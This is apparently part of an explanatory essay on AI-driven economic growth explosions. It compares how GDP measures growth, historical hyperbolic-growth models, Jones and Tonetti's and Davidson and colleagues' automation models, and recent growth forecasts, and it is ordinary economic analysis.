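GDP growth never exceeds 2%. The first doubling of computing raises GDP by a third, the second by a fifth and the third by a ninth. By year 50, computing is infinite but GDP has only doubled. An earlier or steeper explosion in computing would not have raised GDP any further.

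One could defend GDP here because people in this economy have little use for more computing, but it is harder to defend when new goods appear. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, describes an economy that produces a single good, with output growing at 2% a year. Automation raises growth to 30% and makes a second good possible. For 14 years people put all the additional capacity into the second good, until it accounts for 66/67 of spending. From then on, output of the old good doubles every year, while output of the new one stays the same. GDP growth is 100% divided by 67, or 1.5%.

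Without the second good, GDP growth would have been 100%. The invention made people much better off but made measured growth far lower. Trammell and Jones (2026) give a milder example in *When GDP Misleads*. Productivity grows by 5% a year in food and 1% a year in string quartets. Once string quartets are invented, GDP growth falls from 5% toward 1%, although people are better off than they would have been without the music.

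#### Infinitely many explosions and steady growth

In the example with the old and new goods, GDP growth could still explode if output of the old good did, because its share of spending doesn't change. Another example by Trammell rules this out. It has infinitely many goods, each with its own singularity. Good 1 becomes free and unlimited in year 1, good 2 in year 2, and so on, with a continuous range of goods in between. The benefit from any single good is limited, so people take all they want of the free goods and spend their money on those that are still scarce.

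With Trammell's numbers, people buy only goods that are less than a year from becoming free. For a good that is i years away, the weight in spending is 4i·log(1/i) and the growth rate is 1/(i·log(1/i)). The product is always 4. Goods close to their singularity are growing extremely fast but have almost no weight, and the two effects cancel exactly. Adding up over all the goods gives GDP growth of 400% a year, forever. (The number depends only on the units of time. If each year in the example were a century, growth would be 4% a year.)

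Books are a close real example. Anyone can open unlimited digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* for free, but people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. Trammell guesses that this process helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Horii (2024) similarly argues that if a constant number of new goods appears each year, real GDP can keep growing even though the quantity, quality and variety of goods don't grow exponentially.

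In a comment on Trammell's two-good example, Jess Riedel objected that the result comes from people's preferences and has little to do with new goods or automation. The same slowdown occurs if both goods have always been available and people start buying the second only when they have enough of the first. On this view, the slowdown is the familiar problem of essential tasks that improve slowly, and past growth is a reasonable guide to how AI will affect GDP. Trammell had already argued in the post that the effect of new goods is closely related to this problem but distinct from it, since new goods can hold down measured growth even when machines do all the work and the supply of every existing good explodes. Riedel's point about preferences is correct, but forecasting is still difficult because nobody knows how people will want to spend their money when they are a thousand times richer.

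#### Recognizing either type in official statistics

Steady GDP growth would not rule out a Type I or Type II explosion, because the way output is measured can hide an explosion in what machines are able to produce. GDP itself can explode only if the fastest-growing goods keep a large enough share of spending. This is more likely if people want more of what machines already make, and less likely if they keep turning to new things that are still scarce.

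Goods in fixed supply could have the same effect as slow-growing new ones. Trammell gives about a one-in-three chance that something like natural beaches, historical artifacts or the human touch will permanently hold down GDP before its growth has risen more than tenfold. Banning beach rentals could then make measured growth explode again, although it would make people worse off. Trammell thinks GDP growth is about as likely to peak below ten times its present rate as above it, and does not rule out a peak millions of times higher.

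Even with better data on technology, it would take time to establish whether improvement is accelerating. Li and colleagues consider an observer who sees every improvement in AI software and wants to tell a constant rate of improvements from an accelerating one. Capability initially doubles about every four and a half months and, if the rate is accelerating, becomes infinite after about 17 months on average. If each improvement adds 10%, their formula implies that the observer needs about 29 improvements to limit the risk of mistaking either case for the other to 5%. Those would take around 11 months, almost two thirds of the time to the singularity. A statistical office would find this harder because it sees spending on finished goods, not the improvements behind them.

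Trammell suggests using different measures for different questions, such as energy use for how quickly the economy is consuming physical resources. For living standards, Trammell and Jones use the value of a statistical life, which is based on how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. They calculate

growth of lifetime well-being = growth of the value of a statistical life + ρ − interest rate

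For the United States from 1940 to 2024, this gives 6.0% + 1% − 4.7%, or 2.3% a year. By this measure, well-being rose about sevenfold, whereas it roughly doubled by a standard method based on measured consumption. The measure includes the benefits of new goods, but an error of one percentage point in any of the three inputs changes the estimated growth rate by the same amount.

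## What past growth and calibrated models suggest

Growth accelerated for most of history. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer used estimates of world population since one million BC and found that its percentage growth rate was roughly proportional to its size until the second half of the 20th century. This pattern corresponds to the equation dx/dt = c·x^(1+p), where x is population and p is close to 1. Its solution becomes infinite at a finite date.

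Kremer explained the pattern with a feedback loop. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. To test this, he compared regions that rising seas had cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa, which had the most land and people, also had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

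Fitting a curve to this history gives an unreliable date for the singularity. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and calculated, partly as a joke, that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. On that day the population was about 8.3 billion and growing by less than 1% a year.

David Roodman used economic output instead. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, he fitted a hyperbolic curve with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In the fitted model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman's estimate of p is roughly one half, so the formula t* = 1/(p·g0) implies that the world economy should have been growing at about 7% a year in 2019, but it was growing at about 3%.

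Davidson's 2021 report explains why the acceleration stopped. Until about 1880, richer societies had more surviving children, so higher output led to more people and more ideas. Then families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Higher output no longer increased the number of people looking for ideas, so growth in those countries became roughly constant.

This history is better evidence for the theory than for any particular date. It suggests that growth can accelerate for thousands of years when output increases the number of researchers. AI could restore that link, because a richer economy can build more computers. But most output figures from before 1500 are educated guesses. Robin Hanson has also modeled the same history as a few eras of steady exponential growth separated by abrupt jumps, which would not imply a singularity.

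### Nordhaus's tests

In a 2021 paper, Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in more recent data. If capital were becoming a good enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own, productivity and wages should grow faster and faster, and capital should earn a rising share of income. Most of his tests were negative, and productivity growth had not risen. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock had both risen, but at those rates the singularity was a century or more away.

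These indicators look similar in 2026. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That is below the roughly 3% a year of the computer boom in the late 1990s and early 2000s, which Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, calls the only burst of fast productivity growth since the 1970s. Frey prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of using workers and machines more intensively in good times. By that measure, productivity rose only 0.2% in the year to the end of 2025.

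GDP growth rose to an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios. Part of that growth came from investment in AI. Building a data center adds to GDP whether or not the center later makes anyone more productive, so one strong quarter is weak evidence of a growth explosion.

Capital's share of income has moved further toward a singularity than any other indicator. In the US private business sector, it rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, according to figures used by Jones and Tonetti. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that employees' pay and benefits had fallen to 49.6% of national income, which could make 2026 the first year below half since records began in 1929. But if capital's share keeps rising at its 2000–2023 pace, it will not reach 80% until about 2120. Computers' share of income has fallen, whereas Nordhaus's theory requires it to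 rise.

These tests would probably detect an approaching singularity if capital slowly became a better substitute for labor. But they would give little warning if machines learned to do most of the remaining human tasks within a few years, because the data would look normal until then.

### Measuring past automation

A calibrated model can include automation that hasn't happened yet. The most detailed one based on US data is in *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. The model assumes that tasks are complements and uses the history of automation since 1950 to project future automation.

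No statistical agency measures what share of tasks machines have taken over, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry that people could in principle do, and then to judge how far each task had been automated at different dates. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

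They then worked out how fast people and machines had each improved at their tasks. In the March 2026 draft, the steps for private business are as follows:

- Technology that makes labor more effective grew by 2.3% a year.
- Automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks, which raises this number even if nobody gets better at anything. With an elasticity ε of 0.3 between tasks, the effect is 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4% a year.
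- Subtracting one from the other leaves −0.1% a year for improvements in people and all other sources of productivity growth.
- Total productivity still grew by 1.2% a year, so machines must have provided the rest. Since capital earned 35% of income, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

Automating a task adds nothing to productivity at the moment a firm switches, because the firm switches when the machine and the worker cost the same. Productivity rises afterwards, as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while existing machines kept improving at the same pace, the United States would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023.

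The weakest part of this method is the estimate from ChatGPT, which Jones and Tonetti called the key "weak link" in their results in the January draft, warning that the numbers would probably change. If the true rate of automation were half as high, machines would have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, and the historical case for fast machine progress would nearly disappear. Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms automate the tasks with the highest labor costs first. Nobody has tested this directly, though it is plausible because tasks that are hard for people, such as complex arithmetic, are often easy for machines.

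### Small gains for decades

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. A fixed share of output funds this research, and new ideas improve both people and machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and therefore research spending. They set the research feedback φ to −2, as Bloom and colleagues' data suggest, and assume the population grows by 1% a year.

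The simulation starts in 2020, and growth accelerates very slowly. In the March draft, income per person is 3% higher in 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 13% higher in 2060. The growth rate rises from 2.0% in 2020 to about 2.5% in 2060.

The results have changed from draft to draft. The table also includes figures from Jones's slides for a talk in May 2026.

| | January draft | March draft | May slides |
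|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2020 | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Growth in 2060 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Extra income by 2040 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Extra income by 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Extra income by 2080 | 55% | 35% | 38% |

The gains up to 2060 are small in every version. But in January, Jones and Tonetti expected growth to reach at least 5% a year within about a century in every scenario they considered. In the March draft, growth is only 2.9% in 2080. In the summer, Jones still thought growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automated almost all the weak links.

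In the January draft, a moderate 25% increase in research productivity from AI, on top of the automation already in the model, would put income after 20 years at 22% above the old trend instead of 4%. The projection therefore depends a lot on whether AI only continues past automation or also improves research in ways that earlier machines did not.

### Three long-run paths

What happens after 2100 depends on the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities, all of which fit the past equally well.

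If machines eventually do every task, capital's share of income rises to 100% and income becomes infinite at a finite date. This Type II explosion happens because output also funds the research that improves the machines. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth rises for a long time and then falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. In the middle case, the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero without reaching it, and capital's share of income settles at about 36%.

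The paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, because whether machines will ever be able to do the last 3% of tasks makes almost no difference until they do the other 97%. People still did 19% of tasks in 2023, and at the historical rate of automation it would take about 110 years for that share to fall to 3%. In the simulation it takes less time because automation speeds up.

The type of growth on the middle path is sensitive to the calibration. Growth explodes if the combined returns, Jones and Tonetti's counterpart of γ, are above 1. In the January draft they were 1.40, so the middle path was also a Type II explosion and reached a singularity. In the March draft they were 0.95, so growth instead rises toward a constant 19% a year. The economy is nearly the same in both drafts until 2060.

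This value is too close to 1 to settle the question. If capital's share of income stabilized at 38% instead of 36%, with nothing else changed, the combined returns would be 1.01 and the economy would explode. The share was already 42% in 2023. The 19% figure is just as sensitive to its assumptions, since it equals 19 times the rate of population growth. If the population grew by 0.5% a year, long-run growth would be 9.5%, and if the population stopped growing, income would eventually stop growing too.

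### If every machine improved like a computer

Jones and Tonetti also run the model assuming that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. The combined returns are then 2.06. In the March draft, growth passes 6% in 2030 and 9% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some of the tasks. In the May slides, where Jones calls this case "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13% in 2040.

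The elasticity between tasks is still 0.3 in this case, so complementary tasks alone don't prevent a Type II explosion or delay it beyond this century. They do slow it down, and the singularity takes about 40 years to arrive even with returns more than twice as high as an explosion requires.

Actual growth has not followed this path so far. The simulation starts at 4.2% growth in 2020 and passes 5% by 2026, while US productivity is growing by about 2% a year. The fast case is still useful for working out what would happen if machines started to improve this quickly.

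*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, argues that even this case is too slow. It predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it expects robots to do general physical work about as well as people by around 2030. According to the post, a later version of the model's paper assumes an elasticity of 0.2 between human and automated tasks, and this assumption keeps growth slow more than the rate of automation does. But the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer needed for any task that limits output. The remaining bottlenecks would then be things like energy.

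This is right about the model, in which full automation leads to an explosion whatever the elasticity. The blog also has a point that data ending between 2017 and 2023 can't show much of what recent AI does. But its date is weakly supported, because the main evidence is METR's time horizon, which covers software projects. *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of Jones's journal article, reports that the time horizon rose from 11 minutes in June 2024 to 12 hours two years later. That is very fast progress, but it doesn't show that robots will soon be able to do physical work such as rewiring a house.

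### Research fields that help each other

Davidson and colleagues predict much faster growth in their 2026 paper on automating AI research. Their model divides research into fields, such as software, computer hardware and the rest of the economy, whereas Jones and Tonetti use a single stock of ideas. Progress in one field speeds up research in the others. For example, better chips can run more AI researchers, which can improve both the software and the next chips.

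Their condition for explosive growth combines all these links in a matrix, or grid of numbers. Each number is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in one field eventually raises another. Growth is faster than exponential if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1. The eigenvalue is roughly the factor by which a set of improvements grows each time its effects pass through the network. If the network consists only of capital and ideas, the largest eigenvalue is the square root of γ, so the condition is again γ > 1.

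With their calibration, growth becomes explosive once about 13% of tasks are automated. This is surprisingly low, since explosive growth in earlier calculations for the whole economy required machines to do all research and two thirds of goods tasks.

A simplified calculation shows how the threshold can be so low. Suppose AI does a share f of research in every field, production is Cobb-Douglas, and the amount of AI labor equals the quality of software times the quality of hardware times spending, which rises with output. A 1% increase in AI labor then adds f percent to the research effort in each field. The effect on AI labor itself has three parts:

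- Software improves by 1.25f percent, using the returns of 1.25 in *GATE*.
- Hardware improves by 5f percent, because Bloom and colleagues' data on computer chips imply a φ of 0.8, and 1/(1 − 0.8) is 5.
- General technology improves by f/3 percent, which raises output by 0.5f percent once capital has adjusted.

The total is 6.75f percent, which is more than the original 1% if f is above 15%. This is close to the threshold of 13%. Most of the total comes from hardware. If improving chips were as hard as improving the economy in general, the threshold would be 48%. If AI improved only software, with a fixed supply of hardware and no additional spending, the threshold would be 80%.

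So the low threshold is only as reliable as the estimate for chips. That estimate covers 1971 to 2014, when engineers improved computers mainly by shrinking transistors, and transistors can't keep shrinking forever. The calculation also assumes that better hardware helps every kind of research equally, although drug trials, for example, also need patients.

### A singularity within six years

In one of Davidson and colleagues' simulations, the economy reaches a singularity within six years. This requires automation to go far beyond the 13% threshold, because an economy just above the threshold accelerates very slowly.

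The timing is less strange given how fast some of the technologies in the loop are already improving. Jones's article cites estimates that the effective computing power for training AI grows tenfold each year, with better algorithms alone contributing a factor of 2.5. Growing 2.5-fold a year is a continuous growth rate of 92%. With p at 0.2, the formula for the date of divergence gives 1/(0.2 × 0.92), or about five and a half years. With the same p, output growing at 2% a year would take 250 years to diverge.

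If tasks are complements, growth in the model explodes only if automation keeps advancing fast enough to remove the bottlenecks.

### Why the two papers disagree

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the wider divide between economists and AI researchers largely to weak links. Weak links also explain much of the gap between these two papers. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, making AI infinitely productive at tasks that account for 13% of costs would produce a one-time output gain of only 6%, whereas in a Cobb-Douglas economy it would make output infinite.

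But weak links are not the whole explanation, because Jones and Tonetti's own fast case has the same elasticity as their slow one and still explodes before 2060. Other assumptions also separate the papers:

| | Jones and Tonetti | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | One stock, with φ at −2 | Several fields, some with much higher returns |
| Pace of automation | Starts at the historical rate and rises as ideas accumulate | Can be much faster than in the past |
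| What the feedback starts from | Ideas growing by 1% a year | Computing technologies that already improve very fast |

The different treatment of ideas may matter as much as the elasticity. A φ of −2 is an average for the whole economy, and the value for computer chips is much higher. If AI labor depends mostly on chips and software, −2 is too pessimistic for the loop that produces it. The average is more appropriate for the use of AI labor to produce houses, food and medical care.

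The pace of automation is the assumption that new evidence could change soonest. Jones and Tonetti's model needs decades because machines take over less than 2% of the remaining human tasks each year at first. In their approximation, the combined returns are

(0.5% + x/(1 − ε)) / 3%

where 0.5% is the rate at which people improve, x is the initial rate of automation and 3% is the initial growth of output. With x at 1.7% and ε at 0.3, this is about 1. Raising x to 4%, as in the computer industry, doubles it. Lowering ε to 0.2 reduces it to 0.88, which would cut long-run growth on the middle path from 19% a year to about 7%.

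Neither paper measures how quickly AI will automate tasks. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from machines that were mostly built for one purpose, and such machines leave many unusual tasks unautomated. A system that can learn new tasks might automate these faster. Davidson and colleagues show what would follow from fast automation, but their modeled singularity within six years is not evidence that automation will be fast.

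### Forecasts for the next 15 years

The Anthropic Institute's economic scenarios, published in September 2026, cover a much shorter period, ending in 2030. Anthropic employees wrote them, and the company has a financial interest in how much people expect from AI. Even so, growth reaches double digits only in the scenario labeled "extreme", whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that AI could raise growth to 10–15% a year.

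(Jones has also worked for Anthropic since 30 June 2026, while on leave from Stanford. According to the note in the translation of his article, the company first approached him after he had finished it. The January and March drafts with Tonetti and the May slides also date from before he started there.)

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) call growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in advanced economies within the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. They believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but expect it to affect GDP only after long and unpredictable delays.

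Moll and Imas's baseline is a large departure from business as usual. If growth averaged 4.5% for 15 years instead of 2%, output would be about 44% higher than on the old trend. In Jones and Tonetti's slow case, income is only 3% above trend after 20 years. In their fast case, growth passes 10% by around 2040, which conflicts with what Moll and Imas expect.

Moll and Imas may overstate how extreme some of their opponents are. They quote the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and interpret this as growth of 100% a year. But two doublings in a decade would require growth of only about 15% a year. That still exceeds their limit, as does Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast in *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30% a year or more within a decade.

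Most survey respondents expect less than any of this. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares the views of academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group, including employees of AI companies, expects large advances in AI by 2030 but annual US growth of only 2.5%, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts. Experts would expect substantially larger effects if AI advanced rapidly.

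Only some of these forecasts are relevant to whether there will be an explosion, since the others are only about how fast the economy will grow over the next few years.

| Forecast | Growth | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pace | About 2.5% in 2060; infinite income much later if machines do every task | Explosion and faster growth |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer pace | Almost 10% in 2040; infinite income before 2060 unless some tasks always need people | Explosion and faster growth |
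| Davidson and colleagues | Singularity within six years in one simulation | Explosion |
| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% by 2040 | Faster growth |
| Anthropic Institute | Double digits by 2030 only in the "extreme" scenario | Faster growth |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% over the next 10 to 15 years | Faster growth |
| *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* | 2.5% | Faster growth |

Moll and Imas say they aren't arguing about what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100. If they are right about the next 15 years, Davidson and colleagues' fastest simulation won't happen in that time, but Jones and Tonetti's slow path to a singularity still could.
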